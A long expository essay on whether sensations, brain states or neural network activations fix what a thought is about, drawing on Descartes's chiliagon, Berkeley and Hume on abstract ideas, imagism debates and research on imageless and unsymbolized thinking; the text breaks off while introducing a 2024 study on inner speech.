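# Whether sensations, brain states or network activations fix the content of a thought

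## Sensations, thoughts and what it means for one to fix the other

Philosophers of mind distinguish sensory experiences, such as seeing a suitcase, picturing one or silently saying the word "suitcase", from thoughts, such as the thought that the suitcase is too heavy to carry. The two usually occur together. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether the pictures and inner sounds in a person's mind settle what that person is thinking, or whether two people could share all of them and still think different things. The answer bears on how thoughts relate to the brain, because the brain activity that goes with a picture may not be enough for the thought that comes with it. Researchers now face a similar question about whether the numbers inside an artificial neural network settle what those numbers represent.

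### An example and some terms

Suppose Ana and Ben each picture the suitcase in their hallway, and their mental pictures are exactly alike. Ana thinks the cat is hiding behind the suitcase, while Ben thinks nothing is behind it. Neither picture shows a cat, since a cat in that spot would be out of sight.

Ana and Ben are each in a sensory state, which can be a perception, a bodily sensation, a mental image or silently "heard" words. Two sensory states count as the same if they feel or appear the same to the people who have them, so Ana and Ben are in the same one. A thought here is an episode of thinking that something is so. It happens at a particular time, unlike Ana's belief that cats like dark corners, which she still holds while asleep.

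The content of a thought is what it is about and what the thinker takes to be so in thinking it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consciousness and Intentionality* (2002) describes content as what two people share when they think the same thing. Two thoughts about the same object can differ in content. For example, a person can think that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii without thinking that the 44th president was, although both thoughts are about the same man.

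Content needs something to carry it, which philosophers call a vehicle. Martínez (2025), in *Mental Representation*, lists single neurons and the activity of a population of neurons among the candidates. Ana's vehicle is presumably some pattern of activity in her brain, while her content is that the cat is behind the suitcase. The pattern lacks properties that the cat has, such as having fur and being behind the suitcase. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, an essay by a philosopher for AI researchers, applies the same distinction to neural networks. In a program that classifies images, the contents may include dogs' heads, and the vehicles may be activations.

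An activation is the list of numbers that a layer of a neural network computes for one input. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Anthropic, 2026) likens activations to neural activity in the human brain. Weights are the numbers that determine how the network turns one activation into the next. The network learns its weights in training (Jurafsky and Martin, *Neural Networks*, 2024). After that, the weights stay the same while the activations vary with the input.

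### What "fix" means

A fixes B when any two episodes that match in A must also match in B. Philosophers then say that B *supervenes* on A, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience and Determination* uses "determines" for what "fixes" means here.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) illustrates the relation with a perfect forger who copies El Greco's *A View of Toledo* molecule for molecule. The copy must have the same size, weight and arrangement of colours as the original, so the microscopic detail of the canvas fixes those properties, but not who painted it or what a buyer would pay for it.

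The word "can" in the definition matters because fixing depends on what could happen as well as what does. Suppose everyone who ever pictured the Eiffel Tower happened to be thinking about Paris at the time. The picture would then be an excellent clue to the thought, but it would still not fix the thought if someone could have pictured the tower while thinking about iron.

The relation may also hold in only one direction. Jurafsky and Martin describe a tiny network that takes two numbers, each 0 or 1, and computes whether exactly one of them is 1. If its weights are held constant, the input fixes the activation of the middle layer. But the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) both produce the activation (1, 0), so the activation does not fix the input.

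One thing can also fix another without explaining it. The Stanford entry on supervenience cites a law of physics by which a metal's electrical conductivity varies in step with its thermal conductivity. Each fixes the other, but neither needs to be the other's source. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science records a similar, long-standing worry that supervenience may be only a sign that one thing determines another. So even if sensory states did fix thoughts, it would still be unclear whether thoughts get their content from sensations or whether both simply depend on the brain.

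Whether sensations are parts of thoughts is a separate question from whether they fix thoughts. An image or an inner sound would be a non-cognitive part of a thought if it were a component of the thought but not itself a thinking of anything. Such a part need not fix the whole thought, just as two sentences can share a word and differ in meaning. One thing can also fix another without being part of it, as the volume of a perfect sphere fixes its surface area.

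### Three claims about sensations and thoughts

The boldest claim is that a person's sensory state at a given moment fixes what that person is thinking at that moment. Ana and Ben are a counterexample if the description of them is coherent.

A more cautious claim is that two people who had had exactly the same sensations, in the same order, from birth to the present moment would now be thinking the same thing. The case of Ana and Ben doesn't refute this claim, because their histories may differ even though their present images match. Ana may have watched the cat slip behind the suitcase a minute ago while Ben was in the kitchen. Anyone who accepts the claim about the present moment must also accept the claim about histories, since people with matching histories also match in the present, but one can accept the claim about histories without accepting the other. The claim about histories is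 also much harder to refute. No two actual people have had identical sensory lives, so a counterexample has to come from a thought experiment, and the dispute is then about whether the imagined case is possible.

The remaining claim is that sensory states merely accompany thoughts. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Phenomenology*, someone who thinks that Paris is a beautiful city may say so in inner speech and picture the city at the same time. On this view, the inner sentence and the picture occur with the thought but are not parts of it, and neither they nor earlier sensations fix its content. The view is compatible with a close correlation between sensory states and thoughts. It is also neutral on whether there is cognitive phenomenology, that is, whether thinking something has a feel that is not made up of sensory feelings.

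### The central argument

If sensations do not fix thoughts, something follows about the brain. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The same sensory state can accompany different thoughts.
2. Every difference in thought goes with a difference in the brain.
3. So the brain correlate of a thought is not the correlate of its sensory state.

The example of the suitcase and the hidden cat comes from the philosopher Christopher Peacocke, who used it to illustrate that one image can serve for imagining a suitcase and for imagining a suitcase with a cat behind it. Michael Martin made the same point with red apples and perfect wax replicas. In *Mental images, imagining, and the ‘Multiple Use Thesis’*, Stock collects these and other versions and finds that philosophers usually assume the thesis without arguing for it. Its defenders mostly hold that the image supplies part of what a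 person imagines and that a mental act that is not an image supplies the rest.

Stock rejects the thesis that the same image can serve in different kinds of imagining. On the rival view, an image with a given total content can serve in only one kind, whose content is exactly that of the image. Imagining an apple and imagining a wax apple would then involve two different images, even though the real scenes would look alike. Stock also sets aside some cases that only seem to support the thesis. A person who pictures a brunette in a red dress has imagined a woman, a woman in a red dress and a brunette in a red dress, but this is one act of imagining under three descriptions.

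This is a serious challenge to Peacocke's use of the example, but a less serious one to the premise that the same sensory state can accompany different thoughts. Stock's argument is about imagining, whereas the premise is about thinking that something is so. Even if Ana's image has a complete content of its own that includes no cat, she can have the image and also think that the cat is there. Stock would probably not object to this, since she allows that an image can belong to a longer imaginative episode with a different overall content. A critic of the premise has to argue that thinking about the cat must change how things appear to Ana.

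The other premise amounts to the claim that the brain fixes thought. Donald Davidson brought this kind of claim to the centre of the philosophy of mind in 1970, when he wrote that mental characteristics are "in some sense dependent, or supervenient, on physical characteristics". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nearly everyone accepts some version of Davidson's claim. Even a follower of Descartes, who holds that the mind is not physical, can agree that the laws of nature rule out a mental difference without a physical one. Philosophers still dispute whether such a difference is impossible in some stronger sense, but the argument about correlates requires only the weaker version.

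If brain states fix the content of a thought, any difference in content requires a difference in the brain. Externalists deny this because they hold that some content depends on the thinker's surroundings or history as well as on what is inside the thinker. They can still accept Davidson's claim that thoughts cannot differ without some physical difference, since surroundings are physical too.

The conclusion depends on what a correlate is. Fink (2016) reports a widely accepted definition from David Chalmers, on which the neural correlate of an experience is a neural system with a state that is minimally sufficient, but not necessary, for the experience. Any brain activity that is present every time someone has Ana's image is also present in Ben. If that activity were sufficient for Ana's thought, Ben would also be thinking that the cat is behind the suitcase. He is not, so something else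 in their brains must differ.

The argument has a gap, however, because the same image might arise from one brain state in Ana and a different one in Ben. *Mapping and decoding*, a discussion of how neuroscientists match brain states to experiences, explicitly allows several brain states to go with one mental state. A single state of Ana's brain could then be sufficient for both her image and her thought, and a different state of Ben's brain could be sufficient for his. The argument does not rule this out. It shows only that the brain states that can go with the image are not exactly the ones that can go with the thought, and its conclusion is best read that way.

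The term "brain state" has no agreed meaning. Brown (2006), in *What Is a Brain State?*, complains that philosophers had used it for almost fifty years without an account of it, and proposes that a brain state is a group of neurons firing at the same time and the same frequency, against a background condition such as being awake. The premise about the brain is most likely to be true if "brain state" covers everything going on in the brain. Narrower definitions would make the premise more informative to neuroscientists, but also more likely to be false.

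### Four episodes

For example, suppose Ana pictures the suitcase either in daylight or by lamplight, and thinks either that the cat is behind it or that nothing is. Suppose also that the four possible episodes are equally likely.

| Episode | Image | Thought |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Suitcase in daylight | The cat is behind it |
| 2 | Suitcase in daylight | Nothing is behind it |
| 3 | Suitcase by lamplight | The cat is behind it |
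| 4 | Suitcase by lamplight | Nothing is behind it |

Episodes 1 and 2 share an image, as do 3 and 4. Episodes 1 and 3 share a thought, as do 2 and 4. Any two episodes therefore differ in image, thought or both, so if the brain fixes images as well as thoughts, it must be in a different state in each of the four. *Mapping and decoding* states the general rule that explaining N experiences requires N brain states, so a brain area with only five states cannot account for ten experiences.

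Information theory can measure how much uncertainty about a thought remains once the image is known. One bit is the uncertainty in a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely, so four equally likely episodes have log₂ 4 = 2 bits of uncertainty. Someone who learns that Ana is picturing the suitcase in daylight can rule out episodes 3 and 4. Episodes 1 and 2 remain, which leaves one bit of uncertainty about the thought. There was one bit before, so the image in this example gives no information about the thought. Real images are often more informative. If the lamplit image came with the cat thought nine times in ten, and the daylight image came with the other thought equally often, knowing the image would leave about 0.47 bits. For the image to fix the thought, the remaining uncertainty would have to be zero, and not just by coincidence.

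Two neurons are enough to produce four brain states, because each can be on or off. The four states therefore don't require four brain areas, or even separate areas for images and thoughts. Suppose neuron A is on in episodes 3 and 4, and neuron B is on in episodes 2 and 3. An observer could read off the image from A alone, but would learn nothing about the image or the thought from B alone. The observer could read off the thought from both neurons together, because Ana is thinking of the cat exactly when both are on or both are off. So the image's correlate is neuron A, while the thought's correlate is A and B together.

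### Finer and crossing classifications

Calling thoughts "finer" than sensations is a loose way to sum all this up. One classification is finer than another when each of its groups lies wholly inside a group of the other and it makes at least one extra division. Thoughts would be finer than images in this strict sense if the daylight image came only with one or other of the two thoughts about the cat, and the lamplit image came only with the thought that the suitcase is packed. The thought would then fix the image, because an observer who knew the thought could always work out the image, but the image would not fix the thought.

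In the four episodes, however, Ana can think that the cat is behind the suitcase with either image, so the group for that thought, episodes 1 and 3, contains one episode from each image group. Neither classification is finer than the other, so neither the image nor the thought fixes the other. Ordinary thinking seems to be more like this, since the same thought can come with a picture on Monday and with a few silent words on Tuesday.

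When the classifications by sensation and by thought cross, brain states that fix both must be finer than both, not just finer than the sensations. Suppose a brain scan gave different readings for episodes 1 and 2 but the same reading for 3 and 4. Its three readings would be finer than the two images, but they would not distinguish thinking, by lamplight, that the cat is there from thinking that nothing is.

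## The thousand-sided figure: whether a mental image fixes what is thought

A chiliagon is a polygon with a thousand sides, and a myriagon has ten thousand. René Descartes used them in 1641 to argue that understanding a figure is different from picturing it. The argument opens his Sixth Meditation, which SparkNotes' *Of the Existence of Material Things* reproduces in an older English translation. Someone who imagines a triangle understands that it has three sides and also pictures the three lines. The same person can understand just as easily that a chiliagon has a thousand sides, but cannot picture them all. They may picture a blurry figure with many sides, but the same image would come to mind for a myriagon, and it doesn't help them work out how the two polygons differ.

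The geometry supports Descartes. If a regular polygon with n sides has its corners on a circle of radius r, the gap between the circle and the middle of each side is r(1 − cos(π/n)), or roughly 5r/n² when n is large. For a radius of 10 centimetres, the gap is about half a micrometre for a chiliagon and a hundred times smaller for a myriagon, so both would look like circles. Yet anyone who knows that a polygon with n sides has n(n − 3)/2 diagonals can work out that a chiliagon has 498,500 and a myriagon 49,985,000.

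So the same image can accompany different thoughts, which means it does not fix the thought. The example doesn't show that people can think without images, since an image is present both times. Descartes makes that claim separately, about the pentagon, which he thinks a person can either picture or merely understand. He also suggests that imagination, unlike understanding, depends on something other than the mind. One can accept the example and reject both claims.

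In Descartes's *Objections V and Replies*, the philosopher Pierre Gassendi disputes the example. He pointed out that pictures get less distinct gradually, from the triangle to the quadrilateral to the pentagon and onward, and concluded that imagining and understanding differ only in degree. In his view, people who claim to understand the chiliagon know only that the word "chiliagon" means a figure with a thousand angles. Descartes answered that people can prove many things about the chiliagon very clearly, which they could not do if their grasp of it were confused or merely verbal.

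This answers the charge of confusion well, but it is weaker against the charge that the understanding is only verbal. A student could get the right number of diagonals by putting 1,000 into the formula without knowing what a diagonal is. Still, on Gassendi's own account, a person who knows what "chiliagon" means knows something that isn't in the blurry picture.

His objection does point to a gap in the example. If a person silently says "chiliagon" during one thought and "myriagon" during the other, the two sensory states differ, because silently heard words are sensory states too. Descartes's example therefore counts against the claim that the image alone fixes the thought, but not against the claim that the image and the words together fix it.

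### A picture of one triangle

Even a sharp image can fail to fix what is thought. A clear picture of a triangle shows a triangle with particular angles, but the thought that the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees is about every triangle.

John Locke proposed that people form a general idea of a triangle, one that is neither equilateral nor scalene (with three unequal sides) but "all and none of these at once". George Berkeley, in *A Treatise Concerning the Principles of Human Knowledge* (1710), invited readers to check whether they could find any such idea in their own minds. He proposed instead that a particular idea can stand for all others of its sort. A geometer who shows how to cut a line in half might draw a black line an inch long, which represents all lines. Someone might also picture a right-angled triangle with two equal sides while proving that the angles of a triangle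 add up to 180 degrees. Their proof holds for all triangles because they never mention the right angle or the equal sides in it.

Berkeley later conceded that a person may consider a figure merely as triangular, without attending to its particular angles. Considering a figure as a triangle and considering it as a right-angled triangle are different thoughts, but they can share an image, so the difference between them must come from what the person attends to.

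Images may not be as definite as Berkeley's argument suggests. David Hume, in *Of abstract ideas* (1739), argued that they must be, since ideas are copies of sense impressions and nothing can appear to the senses without an exact size and shape. Descartes's blurry polygon seems to have no exact number of sides, which would make it a counterexample. Either way, an image can leave open what a person is thinking about. Someone who pictures an exact equilateral triangle may be thinking about equilateral triangles or about all triangles, and so may someone who pictures a vague one.

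### Imagism and Hume's reply

Imagism is the view that thinking is having images. In the strongest version of the view, a thought is just an image or a series of images, and what the images are like determines what the thought is about, so two people with exactly the same images must be thinking the same thing.

Hume seems to have been an imagist. Sundström (2011), in *On imagism about phenomenal thought*, attributes to him the view that thinking something consists in undergoing a sensory process at the time. This goes further than Hume's claim that people can think only of things they have experienced and combinations of them. Someone could accept that concepts come from past experience but deny that using them requires a present image.

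Hume knew that general thoughts were a problem for imagism, and his solution starts with how people learn words. They notice that several things are alike and give them all the same name. Later, the name brings to mind an image of one of them, along with a habit of calling up images of the others when needed. Iizuka uses Don Garrett's term "revival set" for this group of images. Suppose that someone hears "triangle", pictures an equilateral one and then says that the three angles of a triangle are equal to one another. This is true of the imagined triangle, but images of scalene and isosceles triangles immediately come to mind, and the person sees that it is false of triangles in general.

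Hume gives an example of one image serving for different thoughts. The image of an equilateral triangle an inch high can go with any of five terms: "figure", "rectilineal figure" (one with straight sides), "regular figure", "triangle" and "equilateral triangle". For each of three claims that are true of the pictured triangle, the table below gives a counterexample that a person who understands the terms should be ready to call up. Here, "regular figure" means a polygon with equal sides and equal angles.

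| Term | "Its sides are all equal" | "It has three sides" | "It has only straight sides" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equilateral triangle | None | None | None |
| Triangle | A scalene triangle | None | None |
| Regular figure | None | A square | None |
| Rectilineal figure | A scalene triangle | A square | None |
| Figure | A scalene triangle | A square | A circle |

No two rows are the same, so a person's readiness to call up counterexamples can distinguish five thoughts that the image does not.

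Hume says something similar about colour and shape. Someone looking at a white marble globe cannot separate its colour from its shape. They think about the shape by considering the whole globe while keeping in mind its resemblance to a black globe, and about the colour by keeping in mind its resemblance to a white cube. Similarly, Hume thinks that people generally have no adequate idea of a thousand, only the power to produce one using the decimal system. An imagist could therefore answer Descartes that thoughts of the chiliagon and the myriagon share an image but come with different powers, such as the power to count to a thousand or to ten thousand.

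This is a plausible account of general thought, but it abandons the strongest form of imagism. Hume says that most of the images in a revival set are not in a person's mind when they use the word. Suppose Ana and Ben both picture the same equilateral triangle and silently say "triangle". Ana uses the word for all triangles, while Ben learned it from a set of equilateral blocks and uses it only for shapes like those. Until someone makes a claim that brings a scalene triangle to Ana's mind, their images and inner words may be identical. Their thoughts still differ, because Ana is disposed to call up images of other kinds of triangle and Ben is not.

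An imagist might try to avoid appealing to dispositions by identifying the thought with a longer series of images. Hume allows that people still learning a word like "figure" may run through circles, squares and triangles to get its meaning clear. But no one could run through every figure, and a short series is compatible with several thoughts. Someone who pictures a circle, a square and a triangle could be thinking about figures in general or about the three shapes on a particular poster.

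The claim about sensory histories is easier to defend. Hume thinks that people acquire these habits from past uses of words, and Ben did learn "triangle" from different examples. If the same past experiences always produced the same habits, two people with identical sensory histories would have the same dispositions and, on Hume's account, the same thoughts. But then the histories would fix thoughts because of how experience shapes habits. That is an assumption about human psychology, and one could not infer it from the images.

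Hume's account also has trouble explaining mistakes. He admits that the right counterexample sometimes fails to come to mind, and he blames an imperfection in the person's faculties. But if a thought is about all triangles only because the person is ready to call up all kinds of triangle, then a person who is not ready to call up scalene ones would seem to be thinking about a narrower class, rather than making a mistake about triangles. Attempts to explain rule-following, such as addition, in terms of dispositions face the same difficulty. Hume also cannot explain how the mind finds the images it needs, which he attributes to "a kind of magical faculty in the soul". That problem is less serious, since a habit can exist even if no one can explain it.

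### A more limited imagism

Sundström discusses a modern view that is much more limited than Hume's. On this view, people can think about a sensory quality, such as red or pain, in at least one way that is available only while they experience that quality. Seeing, hallucinating and visualising red all count as experiencing it. Sundström finds a nearly explicit statement of the view in Michael Thau's work and also attributes it to David Papineau, who holds that people can think about an experience by activating a "faint copy" of it.

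Papineau and others use the view to defend materialism, the claim that the mind is physical. Thinking about red in this way involves experiencing red, while thinking about neurons does not. This difference could make experiences seem distinct from brain processes even if they are the same thing.

Strong imagism implies that anyone with a certain image must have a certain thought. The limited view implies the converse, that anyone with a certain thought must have a certain experience. Even if the limited view were true, it would not follow that the experience fixes the thought. Sundström observes that imagists usually accept this themselves. A person can use one patch of colour to think either about red in general or about that exact shade. Ludwig Wittgenstein noted that a person can also use one picture to think either that a man is walking up a hill or that he is sliding down it. Imagists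 of various kinds agree that the image must be combined with what Sundström calls a "cognitive act".

Sundström argues that there is no good reason to accept even the limited view. Philosophers commonly test whether two thoughts differ in content by asking whether a person could rationally believe one while doubting the other, and Sundström's main argument uses this test. Suppose Ana looks at a tomato and thinks that red is her aunt's favourite colour. A moment later she looks away and thinks so again, this time without seeing or picturing anything red. She knows immediately that she is thinking about the same colour, so she can't rationally believe the first thought and doubt the second. The test therefore gives no reason to think that Ana can no longer have the first thought once she looks away.

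Very specific shades are a harder case. If Ana sees the same shade twice, a minute apart, she may not be able to tell that it is the same. She could then rationally believe that she is seeing *this* shade while doubting that she is seeing the shade she remembers. An imagist might conclude that memory cannot supply the thought she has while looking. Sundström replies that Ana's doubt arises only because she saw the shade on two occasions. If she sees it once and then thinks back to that occasion, she has nothing to recognise. The imagist's argument would also prove too much. It would imply that nobody could ever think the same thing about a specific shade on two such occasions, even while looking at it both times, since Ana could equally doubt whether the shades she saw were the same.

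Sundström concludes that the view lacks support, not that it is false. His claim that people can always tell that they are still thinking about the same colour comes from reflecting on his own experience, and he assumes that other people are like him in this respect. That seems reasonable for red, but a determined imagist could dispute it for specific shades.

Sundström also mentions Lawrence Barsalou and Jesse Prinz, who hold that all human thinking involves sensory processes, some of them unconscious. Their views are harder to test against the examples in this section, because two images can appear the same while the unconscious processes behind them differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Imagery* reports that psychologists, too, define imagery by how perceptual processing comes about. If thoughts depend on sensory processes, including unconscious ones, images that appear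 the same could still accompany different thoughts.

### Two thinkers with the same word

Descartes's example left open whether an image and an inner word together might fix a thought. Mendelovici (2010), in *Mental Representation and Closely Conflated Topics*, compares the chiliagon with the megagon, which has a million sides and also looks like a circle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016) extends this comparison to a case where the words match too. Suppose Ana mistakenly uses the word "megagon" for figures with a thousand sides, while Ben uses it correctly. Ana looks at a chiliagon and Ben looks at a megagon, and each thinks, "That's a megagon." The shapes look the same to them and they silently say the same word, but Ana is thinking of a thousand sides and Ben of a million.

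The case has two distractions. Ana and Ben are looking at different objects, which might explain why their thoughts differ. They could instead close their eyes and picture a figure. A critic might also say that Ana learned the word from other people and is therefore thinking about million-sided figures, with a false belief about how many sides they have. This objection doesn't apply if Ana made up the word herself and has never heard anyone else use it.

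Ana's inner speech would differ from Ben's if she had to add "with a thousand sides" silently, as the critic could still insist, and the encyclopedia claims only that their images and words would be likely to match. But it is hard to see why she would have to repeat the definition every time. Berkeley compared words to the letters in algebra, which stand for particular quantities even though a person calculating need not think of those quantities at each step. If that is right, Ana can use her word without silently repeating its definition, and the case is a good counterexample to the claim that a person's sensory state at a given moment fixes what they are thinking. It does not refute the claim about histories, since Ana and Ben presumably came to use the word in different ways.

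Mendelovici holds that mental representation is the same thing as conscious experience, so she would expect a difference in thought to go with a difference in experience. According to the encyclopedia, if Ana's experience feels different from Ben's, the difference plausibly comes from what they are thinking, because their sensory feelings are likely to match. Such a difference would be evidence of cognitive phenomenology and would allow experience as a whole to fix thought even though sensations do not. But the example gives no independent reason to believe that the two experiences feel different, and someone who finds no such difference can still accept that Ana and Ben are thinking of different figures.

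## Thinking without images or inner words: whether sensations are parts of thoughts

The polygons and triangles suggest that images and inner words do not fix a thought, but they could still be parts of it.

"Part" can mean a stage, a component or an inseparable aspect. The opening bars of a song are a stage because they take up some of the song's time. The bass line is a component because it sounds along with everything else, but the bass player could play it alone. The loudness of a note is an inseparable aspect because a note must have some loudness, and that loudness can't exist without the note.

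When Ana silently says "the cat is behind the suitcase" while picturing the suitcase, the word "cat" might be a stage of her thought and the picture a component of it. The sound of the whole sentence might instead be an aspect of a single experience of saying and meaning it.

Sacchi (2016), in *On the Relationship Between Cognitive and Sensory Phenomenology*, holds that in ordinary life the feeling of thinking never occurs without some sensory feeling. She denies that they are the same feeling, because each can vary while the other stays the same. If she is right, a failure to find thoughts without sensations would not show that thoughts are sensations or that sensations are parts of thoughts, because one thing can always accompany another without being identical to it or part of it.

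### Components and companions

Jesse Prinz writes that silently spoken sentences "actually constitute thoughts", in a passage quoted by Montague in *Thought and Cognitive Phenomenology*. On his view, each sentence gets its meaning from an unconscious representation that produces it. So Prinz can say that Ana's inner sentence is her thought and still deny that its sound fixes what she is thinking, since a different unconscious representation could have produced the same sounds.

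Montague objects that this leaves the content of the thought unconscious. If Ana is aware only of the sounds, she is not consciously thinking about the cat. Jorba adds in *The limits of sensory phenomenology* that people experience the sound and meaning of inner speech as a unity, rather than hearing the sounds first and interpreting them afterwards. If only the sounds were conscious, silently repeating a meaningless phrase would feel the same as thinking in words.

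These objections are stronger against Prinz's account of consciousness than against the claim that inner words are parts of thoughts. Someone could agree with Montague that consciously thinking about the cat takes more than sounds and still count the sounds as one part of the thought.

A milder view is that a conscious thought needs some sensory feeling, but no particular one. Fürst (2021), in *Phenomenal Holism and Cognitive Phenomenology*, attributes this view to Peter Carruthers, Bénédicte Veillet and Adam Pautz. They hold that something other than the sensation determines which thought it is, and Pautz looks for this in the role the state plays in the person's mental life.

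William Robinson thinks that even this gives sensations too much importance. In a passage Fürst quotes, he describes the images he had while working out what a difficult sentence meant. He didn't need those particular images to understand it, and he calls them "mere accompaniment". But something can be part of a whole that doesn't need it, as a porch is part of a house. Robinson's observation is good evidence that the images were unnecessary, but much weaker evidence that they weren't part of the thought.

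### One experience or many

Michael Tye denies that experiences have smaller experiences as parts. On his view, as Nes explains in *Thematic Unity in the Phenomenology of Thinking* (2011), a person has at most one conscious experience at a time. If Ana pictures the suitcase while listening to the rain, she is having one experience with a visual aspect and an auditory aspect. An image can then be an aspect of a conscious episode of thinking, but not an experience contained in it.

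Nes thinks that followers of Tye can translate most talk of parts into talk of aspects, and this seems right. The example of Ana and Ben still works after the translation. Just as two notes can match in loudness but differ in pitch, two experiences could match in every visual aspect while the people having them think different things.

Holism, the view that what one part of an experience is like depends on the rest of it, is a greater threat to the example. According to Fürst, Elijah Chudnoff defends a strong version, on which no conscious state could occur without its connections to others. If thinking has a feeling of its own, that feeling and the sensory ones would then depend on each other, so perhaps Ana could not have exactly the same image as Ben while thinking about the cat.

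Fürst assumes only a weak version, that the sensory parts of an experience causally affect each other. She cites the McGurk effect, in which people who watch a woman mouth "ga" while a recording plays "ba" report hearing "da". In another illusion, a louder sound changes how rough or smooth people's palms feel as they rub their hands together. These are effects of one sense on another, so they do not show that a thought must alter an image. A holist needs a further reason to believe that picturing a suitcase is always different when one thinks there is a cat behind it.

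Fürst uses weak holism to argue against the view that sensory feelings determine which thought a person is having. A blind person and a sighted person listening to the same debate have very different overall experiences, and by her account this difference affects what they hear as well as what they see. If they can still think the same thing about the debate, their sensory feelings don't seem to explain why they are thinking it.

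Nes describes a case in which thought may shape sensation. A man hears that a plane has crash-landed at Heathrow. He silently repeats the words, pictures the wreckage and feels a surge of fear about his own upcoming flight. A second man hears the same words but doesn't understand them. He too repeats them, pictures broken cylindrical shapes on a green surface and feels afraid, without knowing why. Nes argues that the two experiences differ, because the first man's words, picture and fear all seem to him to be about the same crash. Nes claims only that the sensations in the two cases are as similar as they can be when one man has the thought and the other lacks it, not that they are identical.

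The man's mental picture of the wreckage has the same subject as his thought, unlike an itch he happens to have at the same moment. This suggests a way to decide which sensations belong to a thought, but sharing a subject with a thought doesn't make a sensation part of it. A photograph and its caption can both be about a plane crash without either being part of the other.

### Whether thoughts unfold in time

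Tye and Briggs Wright argue that thoughts and sensations occupy time in different ways. Siewert, in *On needing time to think*, traces their argument to Peter Geach, who was attacking William James's picture of thinking as a stream. Ana takes a second or two to say "the cat is behind the suitcase" silently, and halfway through she has said only "the cat is". Geach held that she is never halfway through the thought. In his view, all the elements of a thought must be present together, and one thought does not gradually turn into the next. Tye and Wright conclude that thoughts are not part of the stream of experience at all.

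Chudnoff (2015) accepts both of Geach's observations but rejects his conclusion. The whole numbers are separate, yet they all lie on the continuous line of real numbers. Thoughts might likewise come one by one within a continuous stream of experience. Two experiences also do not need to share a part to be joined in a stream, since a sight and a taste can both belong to one larger experience without overlapping.

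Chudnoff's reply seems sound, but Geach's observations still count against the idea that inner words are successive stages of a thought. If a thought has no first half, the word "cat" cannot be a stage of it. The observations do not rule out components, at least if these are images, because a picture of a suitcase can be present all at once. They also do not show that a thought is over in an instant. Ana's thought could last as long as her inner sentence without being built up word by word, just as an organist can hold one note while playing a melody above it.

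*The Dynamic Phenomenology of Occurrent Thinking* (2016) presents thinking as unfolding in time, whereas the usual picture in this debate is static. The dynamic picture is plausible for longer stretches of thinking. Someone working out how many diagonals a chiliagon has goes through several steps, and an inner "nine hundred and ninety-seven" could well be part of one of them. Chudnoff also restricts Geach's observations to simple states such as believing or wondering that something is so.

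### The imageless thought dispute

Between about 1901 and 1907, psychologists at the University of Würzburg tested whether people think without images. They usually set a short task and then asked the person to describe everything that had gone through their mind. Karl Marbe had people lift two weights and say which was heavier. They could describe sensations and images, but could not identify anything as the judgement itself. Narziss Ach gave people instructions such as to add or subtract, and then showed them pairs of digits. The right answer usually came to mind without any memory of the instruction. Karl Bühler asked harder questions, such as whether the person understood a certain aphorism. His participants often reported having a definite thought without words or images.

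*Experience and Theory as Determinants of Attitudes toward Mental Representation* names Wilhelm Wundt in Leipzig and Edward Titchener at Cornell as the leading critics, for different reasons. Titchener and his colleagues repeated the exercise with trained observers and came to the opposite conclusion. Hurlburt and Akhter (2008) recount in *Unsymbolized thinking* that Titchener's group held that a well-trained observer who looked hard enough would always find at least a faint image. The laboratories argued for years without agreeing, and many psychologists took this as a reason to give up on introspection.

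Monson and Hurlburt (1993), in *A Comment to Suspend the Introspection Controversy*, reviewed the original reports and concluded that participants in both places had mostly described the same experiences, and that only the psychologists' interpretations differed. For example, when people at Cornell couldn't analyse a thought into images, the experimenters might attribute this to a failure of analysis, or to images "too faint to describe".

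If this is right, the dispute is better evidence for imageless thought than its reputation suggests, because even the opponents' own participants reported something like it. However, *Imageless Thought* (2006), a philosophy website's discussion of the chapter, calls the chapter provocative but "neither scholarly nor theoretically deep", and asks historians to check it. Russell Hurlburt also had a stake in the result, since he was collecting reports of the same kind.

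### Thoughts caught by a beeper

Hurlburt's participants carry a beeper that goes off at random moments during the day. At each beep they note what they were experiencing just before it, and within 24 hours an interviewer goes through the notes with them. A typical participant records six moments a day over several days.

A woman whom Hurlburt and Akhter call Evelyn was watching an advertisement for an internet provider when the beeper sounded. She was wondering whether that provider was cheaper than her own. When the interviewer asked whether this was in words or in pictures, Evelyn answered that she was "just thinking about it". She used different words each time she described the thought, but the meaning stayed the same. People who report inner speech, by contrast, usually become confident about the exact words.

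Hurlburt and Akhter call this unsymbolized thinking. They describe such thoughts as complete and specific, and say they typically arrive all at once, which fits Geach's account of thinking. Two such thoughts sometimes occur together. A woman dragging her feet along a hallway was thinking that it made her sound old and also that she should throw her dirty clothes on the pile. The sound of her feet shares its subject only with the first thought, so Nes's idea of a common theme could associate it with that thought even though she heard it during both.

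In a study by Christopher Heavey and Hurlburt, 30 students at an American university reported unsymbolized thinking in 22% of their sampled moments. The rate for individual students ranged from zero, for eight of them, to 80%. Those eight may think differently from the others, or may describe the same kind of experience in another way.

Carruthers has argued that people do have thoughts without words or images, but that these thoughts are never conscious. He thinks that when the beeper sounds, people quickly infer what they must have been thinking and mistake the inference for an observation. For example, one woman looking at a box of cereal reported wondering, without words, whether it would go to waste and whether it was too expensive. Anyone who knew that she rarely ate breakfast and was careful with money might have guessed the same.

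Hurlburt and Akhter reply that people who invent an explanation would be expected to invent a plausible one. Many participants at first believe that all thinking is in words, and are uncomfortable reporting a thought without any. Inner speech would have been the easier answer, and newcomers often give it, then withdraw it after more practice.

This reply is persuasive when the participant was reluctant, but less so for participants who never believed that thinking required words, and Hurlburt and Akhter say there are some. An interviewer who has seen hundreds of such reports might also unintentionally lead people to give similar ones. Hurlburt and Akhter acknowledge this and call for studies by researchers who have no connection with their group.

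### People with little inner speech

Nedergaard and Lupyan (2024) compared how 47 people who reported a lot of inner speech and 46 who reported little did on four tasks. They recruited both groups from 1,037 people who had filled in a questionnaire about how they think.

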